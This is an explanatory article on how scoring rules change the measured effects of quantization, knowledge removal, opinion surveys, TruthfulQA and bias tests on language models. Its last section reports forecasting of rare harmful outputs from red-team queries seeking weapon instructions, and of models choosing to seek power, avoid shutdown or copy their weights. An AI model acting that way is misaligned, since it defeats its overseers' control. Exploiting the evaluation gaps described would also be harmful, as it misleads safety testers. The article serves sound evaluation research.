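$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = \Delta_{\text{true}} + \Delta_{\text{instrument}}$$

The instrument is the whole test procedure, including the prompt, the order of the options and the scoring rule. The second term is the change in the procedure's error between the two versions of the model.

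Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share π of the questions. The test marks a share *s* of the known answers right and a share *c* of the unknown ones wrong. The measured accuracy is then *s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π). Writing 0 for before and 1 for after, the measured change is

$$(s_0 + c_0 - 1)(\pi_1 - \pi_0) + (s_1 - s_0)\,\pi_1 - (c_1 - c_0)(1 - \pi_1)$$

The first term is the true change multiplied by a constant. If the test is better than chance, that constant lies between zero and one, so an error that stays the same can shrink an effect but can't create or reverse one. The other two terms are zero unless the error changes.

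These figures are invented. The test marks the model right on 95% of the questions it knows the answer to, and the model at first gets 25% of the others right by guessing.

| Case | Answers known, % | Unknown answers marked right, % | Accuracy, % | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge falls, error constant | 60 → 50 | 25 → 25 | 67 → 60 | −7 |
| Knowledge constant, error shifts | 60 → 60 | 25 → 45 | 67 → 75 | +8 |
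| Both change | 60 → 50 | 25 → 45 | 67 → 70 | +3 |

In the last row, the model's score has risen even though it has lost a sixth of its knowledge. This could happen if the change biased the model toward the first option and the test usually lists the correct answer first.

For real multiple-choice questions, nobody can tell which answers a model knows, so *s* and *c* are unknown. Abbas and colleagues instead compare the changes that different scoring rules measure on the same questions.

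### Eight small models, compressed

The change here is quantization, which uses fewer bits to store each of the numbers that make up a model. At 16 bits each, 1.7 billion numbers take up about 3.4 gigabytes, and at 4 bits each they take up about 0.85. Rounding the numbers this way slightly alters the model's predictions, and developers usually accept the smaller version if its accuracy stays close to the original's.

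Abbas and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits. HaluEval, one of their tests, asks a model to choose between a correct answer and a made-up one. For SmolLM2-1.7B, going from 16 to 4 bits changed accuracy on the same 2,000 HaluEval questions as follows (the released order is the dataset's own):

| Scoring rule | Change, points | Statistically significant |
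|---|---|---|
| Cloze, token-normalized | +9.8 | yes |
| Cloze, raw | +0.8 | no |
| Letters, released order | −13.6 | yes |
| Letters, averaged over both orders | −7.3 | yes |

Depending on the row, compression made the model much better at rejecting false answers, made no clear difference, or made it much worse.

Sampling noise doesn't explain the gain in the first row. In an earlier run of the same comparison, which gave +9.7 points, 14.0% of the answers changed between right and wrong. This means about 237 answers changed from wrong to right and only about 43 from right to wrong. Compression had a systematic effect on the token-normalized scores, but the results under the other rules give little reason to think the model became better at telling true from false.

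The raw and token-normalized scores use the same log-likelihoods and differ only in how they treat length. Suppose a correct answer has six tokens and a log-likelihood of −9.0, while a false one has two tokens and −9.6. If compression lowers the log-likelihood of every token by 0.2, the correct answer falls to −10.2 and the false one to −10.0, so the raw score now picks the false answer. The token-normalized scores go from −1.5 and −4.8 to −1.7 and −5.0, so that rule still picks the correct answer. A general loss of confidence can therefore lower accuracy under the raw score alone. Length is a plausible explanation for what happened to SmolLM2, though the mechanism may have been different. The measured changes differed significantly between the two rules in 6 of 64 comparisons, all of them on HaluEval.

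SmolLM2-1.7B was not an isolated case. With token-normalized cloze scores, six of the eight models changed significantly on HaluEval at 4 bits. The table shows what the other rules found for those six:

| Model | Token-normalized change | Raw | PMI | Letters, released order | Letters, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +9.8 | – | – | opposite | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −8.8 | – | – | opposite | – |
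| SmolLM2-360M | +6.1 | – | – | same | same |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −5.4 | – | same | – | – |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +3.0 | same | – | same | opposite |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.9 | – | – | same | – |

"Same" and "opposite" mark significant changes in the same or the opposite direction, and a dash means no significant change. None of the six effects is significant in the same direction under all three cloze rules. Across all the tests, ten changes were significant with token-normalized scores. Only one of them, a loss of 3.9 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B on ARC-Easy, was also significant in the same direction with both raw and PMI scores.

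### When compression moves the preferred position

Several of these models answer lettered questions largely by position. HaluEval's released order always puts the correct answer first, and SmolLM2-135M scores 97.5% in that order and 0.5% in reverse. The average of the two, 49.0%, is about what guessing would give. TinyLlama-1.1B has the opposite bias, scoring 18.8% in the released order and 80.2% in reverse.

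A fixed preference for one position would hide real changes in knowledge, but it couldn't produce a false change. To test whether the preference was fixed, Abbas and colleagues measured how often each model chose the first-listed option. They counted both orders together so that a preference for a particular answer wouldn't look like a preference for a position. Quantization to 4 bits changed this rate significantly in all eight models, raising it in five and lowering it in three, by up to 11.0 points. On ARC-Easy alone, the rate for SmolLM2-360M rose by 59.5 points.

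The single-answer version of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, was released with the correct answer listed first, so a shift in a model's position preference can change its score. Accuracy changed significantly after compression in 10 of the 32 lettered comparisons but in none of the 48 cloze comparisons. According to Abbas and colleagues, the lettered changes are largely consistent with the shifts in position preference. An evaluator who used only letters could have reported these results as changes in truthfulness.

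Spreading the correct answers evenly over the positions helps, but the comparison can still mislead. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly when it ignores position, but chooses by position alone on 10% of them before compression and 30% after. Its accuracy falls from 65.5% to 56.5%, though it has lost no knowledge. The drop still matters to someone who will use the model to choose from lettered lists.

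### More than noise

Most of the measured changes were small, so some disagreement between the formats is expected. To estimate how much, Abbas and colleagues repeatedly split each set of questions into random halves and correlated the changes measured on the two halves. The correlation was 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for letters. If both formats measured the same underlying change, the correlation between their results should be at most about √(0.70 × 0.84) = 0.77.

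The observed correlation was 0.10. Raw and token-normalized cloze scores, by contrast, correlated at 0.60, close to their own ceiling of 0.62. Cloze and lettered scores changed in the same direction in only 10 of the 18 cases where either showed a significant change.

Position preference can't be the whole explanation. The researchers rescored the questions from HaluEval, ARC-Easy and BBQ (a social bias test) with every option in every position, which cancels a constant position preference. The correlation with the cloze results rose only to 0.13, and the measured changes still differed significantly between the two formats in 14 of 64 comparisons. Compression may also affect how well a model ties letters to answers, or how it compares options seen together, but the experiments don't separate these possibilities.

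All eight models are small by current standards, and three score at chance with answer letters even on ARC-Easy. The disagreement may well be smaller for larger models, which handle letters far better, but this is a guess because the study tested none. The study also covered only two quantization methods.

### Equal scores and changed answers

A model can have the same accuracy before and after a change but get different questions right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and found exactly the same accuracy in 145. In half of those 145, more than 7% of the questions had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, on an MMLU subject with 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

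*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) earlier called these changes "flips" and found that they could exceed 5% of answers when accuracy moved by 2 points or less. It describes the fact that as many answers improve as get worse as hard to explain. Guessing would explain part of it. If a model guesses on 40% of four-option questions and compression reshuffles its guesses, 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5% of all answers go from right to wrong, and another 7.5% go the other way. Flips alone are therefore poor evidence of lost knowledge, but they are still worth counting because the compressed models with many flips also did significantly worse in a test of written dialogue.

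Pairing the answers question by question also makes a comparison more sensitive. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 60% to 57%. Treated as two separate samples, the scores differ by about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But suppose the paired answers show that 80 went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives the probability that 130 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is about 1%. A significant result is evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show whether the change was in the model's knowledge or in how it responds to the format. The 9.8-point gain for SmolLM2-1.7B was clearly significant on this test.

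Written answers have the same weakness. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), models had to recover from a failed tool and submit a number. With one prompt, an 8-bit Llama model succeeded 38 times and the 4-bit version 20 times under a tolerant rule that accepted an expression in place of the number. But 30 of the 8-bit successes were expressions, compared with 3 of the 4-bit ones. Scoring the same outputs with a strict rule leaves at most 8 successes against 17, which reverses the comparison. The strict rule is right when the answer goes to a program that can't evaluate the expression, and the tolerant rule is better for measuring whether the model recovered.

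### Removing hazardous knowledge

Some developers change a model to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and many of them check the result with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark). Its multiple-choice questions cover harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous expertise. The goal is a low score, so a scoring rule that understates what the model knows makes the model look safer than it is.

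In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents on the hazardous topic. Before comparing the models, they looked for shortcuts in the biology part of WMDP. Always choosing the longest option would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. Three other models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the options without the questions.

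The researchers built two stricter tests from the 1,273 questions. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, and kept the lettered format for the other 868. If the models had succeeded independently, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they were probably using many of the same clues. Some models may also have worked out the missing question from the options, in which case the filter removed some good questions too.

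The second test used length-normalized cloze scoring on 1,076 questions. It excluded another 197 that OpenAI's o3 had flagged as making no sense without their answer options.

The shortcuts made filtering look more effective. A model with a weaker filter scored 11.6 points lower than the unfiltered model on the full test, 16.5 points lower on the shortcut questions and 9.3 points lower on the rest. The shortcut questions make up 32% of the test but account for about 45% of the overall drop. Perhaps a model that has read less about a subject is also worse at spotting which option sounds right.

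The two stricter tests also disagree about which safeguard works better. Circuit breaking leaves the training data alone and instead trains the finished model further, so that texts on the topic scramble its internal activations. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the models, gives these scores, in percent:

| Version | Letters, shortcuts removed | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
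| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 |

Circuit breaking lowers the score more than filtering does under letter scoring (13.5 points versus 7.6), but less under cloze scoring (7.3 versus 11.9). Each gap between the two safeguards is about two and a half standard errors, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The reversal disappears when adversarial training strengthens the circuit breaking, because that version lowers the cloze score about as much as filtering does and the letter score by more.

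Filtering may have removed the facts from the model but left its ability to rule out weak options when the prompt lists them together. The cloze test also can't show much difference, because even the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance. The filtered model already scores at chance, so the test couldn't register any further loss.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether their filter had changed what the test measured. The filter might have removed many multiple-choice quizzes from the training data, and a model that had seen fewer quizzes could score worse without knowing less. They therefore trained the unfiltered model and the one with the weaker filter on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that matched their list of hazardous terms. The lettered score rose by 2.1 points for the unfiltered model and 2.0 for the filtered one, so the gap between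 them stayed at just under 10 points. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity with the format didn't cause the gap.

A lettered score near chance can also come from a model that has stopped working properly. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve ways of removing knowledge from Llama 3 8B. Two of them, NPO and RMU, lowered its WMDP accuracy to 28% and 27%. But the share of written replies containing the correct answer fell from 70% to 2% with NPO and to 16% with RMU. NPO had lowered the scores of all four letters together, and in the published example the model repeated a meaningless string. RMU had kept the letters' scores closer to the original and changed their order. Comparing only the scores of A, B, C and D with one another doesn't reveal this difference, but adding up their probabilities before and after the change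 would. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, also found that letter scores and answer-text scores can lead to different conclusions about whether removal worked, and they recommend reporting several formats.

### A procedure for before-and-after tests

1. Choose the questions and the main scoring rule before seeing any results. An evaluator who runs ten independent tests at the usual 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.
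2. Run both versions on identical questions and prompts. For 8-bit models, keep the batches identical too, since Abbas and colleagues found that regrouping the questions could change up to 6.4% of the choices.
3. Save the log-likelihood and length of every option, to allow rescoring under other rules.
4. Use at least two scoring rules. Under each, count the answers that improved and the answers that got worse.
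5. If the prompt lists the options, repeat the test with their order reversed, and report how often each version of the model picks the first one.

| Result | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|
| All rules and both orders agree on direction | The effect is probably real, and its size is the range across the rules |
| The cloze rules disagree with each other | Nothing yet; compare questions with short and long correct answers |
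| The two option orders disagree | Position preference has probably changed; average over all positions and test again |
| Cloze disagrees with letters averaged over all positions | Any claim has to name the format |

Abbas and colleagues are stricter about small models. They measure the effect with cloze scoring, accept it only if different corrections agree on its direction and significance, and don't treat lettered scores as a check. Requiring significance every time will miss some real effects, because a loss of three points can be significant under one rule and fall just short under another. Testing whether the two rules measure different changes on the same questions is better, and Abbas and colleagues also do this.

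By these standards, O'Brien and colleagues have good evidence that filtering reduced what their models know. Scores fell in both formats, and the extra training makes the most obvious artifact unlikely. It is still unclear whether filtering removes more knowledge than plain circuit breaking. An evaluator couldn't even tell whether compression made SmolLM2-1.7B better or worse on HaluEval.

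## Measuring opinions, biases and other dispositions

Evaluators also use multiple-choice questions to find out what a model tends to say when there is no correct answer, such as which political opinions it expresses or which stereotypes it repeats. Without an answer key, scoring mistakes are harder to notice. An evaluator who sees a near-chance score on a science test can suspect the format, but an even split on a question about taxes could be a real result. The exact probabilities also matter more. A knowledge test counts a right answer the same whether the model prefers it by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1, but an opinion survey is meant to measure that difference.

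### Three different targets

Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the tax on petrol, with the options A (yes), B (no) and C (not sure). The most probable first token is "As", with a probability of 0.90, which starts the reply "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". The letters A, B and C have probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. About one reply in 10,000 urges the user to stop paying tax. These figures are invented.

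| What the evaluator wants to know | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which listed option the model leans towards | rescale the probabilities of A, B and C to add up to one | 60% yes, 30% no, 10% not sure |
| What a user would see | generate replies and classify them | about 90% express no opinion |
| How often a rare reply occurs | sample a very large number of replies, or compute the probability of particular wordings | 1 in 10,000 |

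All three results are correct, but an evaluator who reports that the chatbot supports the tax 60% of the time has misstated what one of them measures.

### First tokens and refusals

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's first-token choice differs from its written answer on opinion questions. They tested six instruction-tuned models released in the second half of 2023: Llama 2 Chat in three sizes, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The 414 questions about public issues came from OpinionQA, which is based on Pew Research Center surveys. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The researchers trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies to identify the choice in each written answer. The classifier was right on 99% of test replies, compared with 55% for simple text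 matching.

The two methods disagreed on 66.2% of the answers for Llama 2 7B Chat and on 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals explain much of this. Llama 2 7B Chat refused to answer up to 51.4% of the time, and the 70B version less than 10%. If the 66.2% and 51.4% come from the same prompt, at least 14.8 percentage points of the mismatch have another cause, such as replies that open with "Sure".

Telling the models more firmly to start with a letter reduced the mismatch for all but one of them. Showing them an example of the format worked less well. With an example ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B Chat's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the firmest instruction. Changing the example's answer to "A/B/C" shifted the choices towards A and B. Opinion questions, unlike those in a knowledge test, have no correct answer for an example to show, so the example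 may simply suggest a letter.

Written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the options were reordered, for every model except Mixtral. With the loosest instruction, the entropy of Llama 2 7B Chat's answers was 1.19 for first tokens and 0.41 for written replies. Some of that stability may come from refusals, because a model that refuses in all ten orders has an entropy of zero.

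Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, which could affect only its score. If a model refused every question in a survey of moral views, first-token scoring would still record an opinion for each one.

Some studies routinely remove refusals. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) discards every first token that doesn't mean "yes" or "no", such as the "As" of "As an AI model I cannot...". The rescaled result doesn't show how rarely the model answered, so evaluators should also report how much probability they discarded.

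### Does the mismatch persist in newer models?

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, found almost no mismatch between models' first-token probabilities and the choices in their sampled replies. They had models answer the World Values Survey in the role of, for example, a young person from Ethiopia. For four models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average similarity between the first-token probabilities and the choices in 100 sampled replies was 0.980, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. On the same scale, the similarity between the nine models in the main study and the real survey answers was only 0.54 to 0.74.

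The prompt explains this close agreement. It contained three worked examples asking for the sum of 1 and 1, with the correct answer under a different letter each time, so the models saw the format without seeing an opinion. When a model replies with a single letter, sampling at a temperature of 1 draws that letter according to its first-token probability, so the two methods must agree, apart from sampling noise. The result shows that the examples fixed the format, but it doesn't show that first tokens predict longer replies. Jian and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to questionnaires with fixed options.

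Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, judged first tokens less favourably. They used ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families to predict how real people had answered four political surveys in the United States and Germany, simulating 32 million answers with eight methods. The F1 score in the table measures how well the predictions match individual people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement is Fleiss's kappa across different versions of the answer options, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

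| Method | F1 gain over first-token scoring, 2016 US vote | F1 gain, 2025 German vote | Agreement, models of 32 to 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | – | – | 0.27 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.32 |
| Written choice, with invalid options blocked | 0.148 | 0.218 | 0.74 |
| Free reply, which the model then classifies | 0.127 | 0.184 | 0.76 |

Supplying the opening words made no statistically significant difference on these two surveys. First-token methods did worst with small models, partly because they more often gave invalid answers. Reasoning models were especially prone to invalid answers. The study tested predictions of what people said rather than what the model itself would write, so it bears only indirectly on the mismatch that Wang and colleagues measured.

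A high first-token probability may also reveal little about the rest of a reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B puts nearly all its probability on one opening token when answering school mathematics questions. Forcing it to begin with a less likely token hardly changed how often it reached the right answer, so the opening seems to be mostly a matter of style, at least in mathematics.

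### Sampling an opinion and describing one

Researchers who simulate a population often ask a model the same question many times and treat each reply as one respondent's answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show why this can fail. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 replies. When they asked it to describe the distribution in one reply, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

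Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some tasks, the log-probabilities of the top two answers differed by 14. A 70/30 split requires a difference of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but the API allows at most 2.

The researchers then compared both approaches with Pew survey results on 100 questions. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Asking 100 simulated people gave an error of 0.46, and asking once for the whole distribution gave 0.22. When they asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, the answer never varied in 57% of cases.

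Further training seems to make the problem worse. In tests where the model had to follow a stated distribution, OLMo 2's error rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.442 after the last stage of training. A probability near one for "agree" is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned that nearly everyone agrees. Asking the model for the distribution predicts public opinion better, but it measures the model's estimate of other people's views, not the view the model itself tends to express.

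### Survey answers after balancing the order

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested whether survey answers read from first tokens reflect the questions at all. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, on subjects such as sex, health insurance and income, to 43 models ranging from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4. The real answers came from US Census Bureau data.

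They measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the options with normalized entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0.29 for a 95/5 split between two options. The entropy of people's answers varied widely across questions. Respondents split almost evenly on sex, for example, while most answered "no" when asked whether they had given birth in the past year. But each model's entropy was much the same across questions. All the models also had a substantial bias in how often they chose A.

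The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options, or over a sample of orders when there were too many to test. The base models' entropy rose to about 1 on every question, regardless of model size. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even for GPT-4, which came closest to the human data, only 6 of the 25 answers were closer to the census than to an even split.

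This changes how one should read claims that a model represents a certain group. A model that splits its answers evenly will appear closer to a group that divides 55/45 than to one that divides 90/10, whatever the issue. Earlier research reported that base models were most aligned with moderates and people on lower incomes, and least aligned with widowed people and those over 65. In the surveys behind that finding, the first two groups have the most evenly split answers within their demographic categories, and the other two have the least evenly split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in two other collections of opinion surveys.

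A model can have a preference and still show an even split after averaging. Suppose a model prefers "yes" to "no" with log-odds of 1, which alone would give "yes" a probability of 0.73, but also prefers the letter A to B with log-odds of 4. "Yes" then has a probability of 0.993 when it is labelled A and 0.047 when it is labelled B, and the average is 0.52. Averaging the probabilities removes the letter preference but also hides most of the preference for "yes". Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the 0.73. This effect of averaging probabilities may explain some of the even splits among small models, which preferred A most strongly, but probably not all of those among the larger ones.

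### Forced choices in political tests

The Political Compass Test asks people whether they agree with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". They choose from four answers, ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

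Without this pressure, they gave the test to ten instruction-tuned models in January 2024 and only listed the possible answers. Three of the four GPT models and Zephyr 7B never gave a valid answer, and the fourth GPT model gave one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers 75.8% of the time. In 95% of a sample of 100 invalid replies, the model said it couldn't hold an opinion, and in 63% it gave arguments for both sides. Only 6% were outright refusals.

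The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One version of Mistral 7B complied every time, but the two GPT-4 models almost never did. A table of political positions based on forced answers therefore compares models that respond very differently to the pressure.

Small changes in wording also changed the results. Across ten phrasings of the opening question, Mistral's economic score ranged from −3.6 to −6.0, where lower numbers are further left. The shifts between phrasings were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart.

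Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write longer texts, such as blog posts, about each proposition, to compare with their multiple-choice answers. GPT-4 then judged whether each text agreed with the proposition, and its judgments matched human labels at least 99% of the time. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in the longer texts. Mistral 7B did the same on 23 propositions, and neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any.

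Most of these changes made the models look more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions. But since every change was from agreement to disagreement, the cause may be a general tendency to agree with statements in one format or to reject them in the other. This explanation fits one of the earlier studies, in which GPT-3.5 looked considerably more centrist when researchers negated the propositions. A test with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements would help separate political views from a habit of agreeing.

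The prompts for the longer texts also pressured the models, by telling them to take a clear stance. These texts show what a model writes when a user asks it to argue a position, which may differ from what it says by default.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the forced test on the grounds that open answers would be too expensive for a study with millions of replies, and cites evidence that the direction of models' political bias is the same across questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this, since GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten phrasings. The test may be adequate for finding which quarter a model falls in when it has to choose, but it is a poor basis for ranking two models a point or two apart or for predicting what either would write in an essay.

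### TruthfulQA's different scores

TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Its 817 questions have correct answers, but the benchmark also tests a disposition, because a model can avoid falsehood by not committing itself. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) had models write answers and judged them by hand. They counted any reply that asserted nothing false as true, including "No comment", so they also recorded whether each reply was informative.

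| Model | True, % | Informative, % | Both, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.6 | 54.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.8 | 90.0 | 18.2 |
| UnifiedQA 60M | 58.0 | 49.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3 175B, usual prompt | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3 175B, prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

GPT-J is much less truthful than the far smaller GPT-Neo, but it gives nearly twice as many answers that are both true and informative. UnifiedQA, a tiny question-answering model, matches GPT-3's best result for truthfulness, mainly because its answers contain so little information. A human participant answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and 87% both truthfully and informatively.

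The likelihood versions remove the option of saying nothing useful, because they only compare listed answers. *LoFiT* (2024) describes the two usual ones. Both use cloze scoring. MC1 gives a point if the one correct answer has a higher log-likelihood than every false one. MC2 uses several correct answers and gives the share of the total probability that falls on them:

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{\text{true answers}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{\sum_{\text{all answers}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}$$

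Suppose two true answers have probabilities of 0.010 and 0.008, and two false ones have 0.012 and 0.002. MC1 is zero because a false answer has the highest probability, but MC2 is 0.018 / 0.032, or 0.56. If instead one true answer has a probability of 0.020 and five false ones have 0.010 each, MC1 is one and MC2 is 0.29. MC2 therefore depends on how many true and false answers the test's writers listed. Neither measure corrects for length, so both tend to favour short answers.

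MC1 and MC2 can also rank models differently. In *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024), LLaMA 7B scores 23.6% on MC1 and 41.2% on MC2, while Llama 2 7B scores 24.6% and 37.8%. The models are effectively tied on MC1, where the difference amounts to eight questions, but LLaMA leads by more than three points on MC2.

MC2 doesn't always mean the same thing. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines it as the share of questions on which the true answers have a higher total probability than the false ones. Under this definition, the example that scored 0.56 would score 1.

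For the original models, truthfulness declined with size in both written answers and likelihood scores. GPT-J was 17 points less truthful than GPT-Neo 125M in writing and 12 points less truthful on the likelihood score, which is essentially MC2. Lin and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the decline wasn't an artifact of human grading. But the likelihood score couldn't have shown that the larger model also gave more useful true answers.

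Scores for written answers depend on the judge. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to replace the human graders. This judge agreed with the graders on 90% to 96% of answers from the largest model in each family, but on only 79.8% of the answers GPT-3 gave to a "long-form" prompt. The lower agreement is a concern for current chatbots, which often write several paragraphs. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) uses MC1 as its main measure for comparability, and notes that labels from such judges aren't directly comparable with its own scores for generated answers.

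### Biases that appear only in some tasks

Likelihoods can give a steadier measurement, but they may measure the wrong thing. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) looked for social bias in several ways in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*. They first assigned models a persona, such as "You are a female", and tested them on 1,800 MMLU questions. Of 720 comparisons between personas, only five were statistically significant, fewer than chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level.

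They repeated this test with likelihoods on Llama 3.1 8B. The average standard deviation of the scores was 1.3 points, compared with 2.0 when the model wrote its answers. They conclude that likelihood scoring is more stable. This was a small side test on one model. A method can be stable simply because it is insensitive, so the result doesn't show which method detects bias better.

The choice of task mattered far more. When users stated their sex and asked whether their answer to an MMLU question was right, every significant difference favoured women, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers then had users ask what salary to request in a job interview. They collected 30 replies from each of four models for every combination of persona, field and seniority. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 (27.8%) were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 20. The suggested salaries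 were often lower for women than for men, and mostly lower for refugees than for expatriates.

A study that used only MMLU, with either scoring method, would have found almost no bias in models that give men and women different salary advice. Even on a test designed to measure bias, the format can determine the result. Abbas and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B answered "unknown" to 0.6% or 47.8% of ambiguous questions, depending on how the questions were presented.

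### Estimating rare behaviour from probabilities

Probabilities have a clear advantage when the behaviour is too rare to appear in a sample. If a reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 samples is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. An evaluator would need roughly 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. But if the evaluator already knows the exact text to look for, a single run of the model gives its probability, however small.

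*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used output probabilities to predict failures that a normal safety test would miss. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, each designed to elicit instructions for making the substance. For each query, they computed the probability that Claude would reply with a specific sentence containing those instructions.

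Low probabilities add up over many queries. If query *i* produces the behaviour with probability *p*ᵢ and each query gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a behavior, the chance that at least one does is 63%, but a tester who tried 100 of them would almost certainly not see it.

To forecast the probability for the most dangerous query in a large set, the researchers took the ten highest probabilities from a small test, converted each to −log(−log *p*), and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line predicts the maximum for a larger number of queries. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was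 a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far worse. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the probabilities, was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk more than twice as often.

The probability of one sentence is only a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words:

$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid x) = \sum_{\text{harmful replies } y} P(y \mid x) \;\ge\; P(\text{replies that begin with one harmful wording} \mid x)$$

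The bound can be very loose. If each token in a twelve-token sentence has a probability of 0.5, the sentence has a probability of about 1 in 4,000. If 500 equally probable wordings gave the same information, the behaviour would occur about 12% of the time. The bound also fails if the model sometimes continues the sentence in a way that makes it harmless, for example by adding that the method doesn't work.

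Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence, given all the words before it. This probability is higher than that of the full sequence, but it isn't a lower bound on how often an ordinary user would see such output, because it leaves out the probability of the earlier words. If the earlier words have a probability of 0.001 and the key word then has a probability of 0.4, the model produces the whole sequence 4 times in 10,000. The key word's probability matters when an attacker can write the start of the model's reply.

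To test the approach without relying on one wording, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a key word. The forecasts remained useful, correctly predicting 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half its attempts. Sampling also works for models that reason before they reply, where the probability of a fixed sentence straight after the prompt is not very informative.

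Jones and colleagues applied the same method to questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying a model's weights elsewhere. Each question offered two actions, and they measured the probability that the model would choose the harmful one. Their forecasts of that probability were off by an average of 0.05. However, they acknowledge that a model's choice between two listed actions might not match what it does when no actions are listed.
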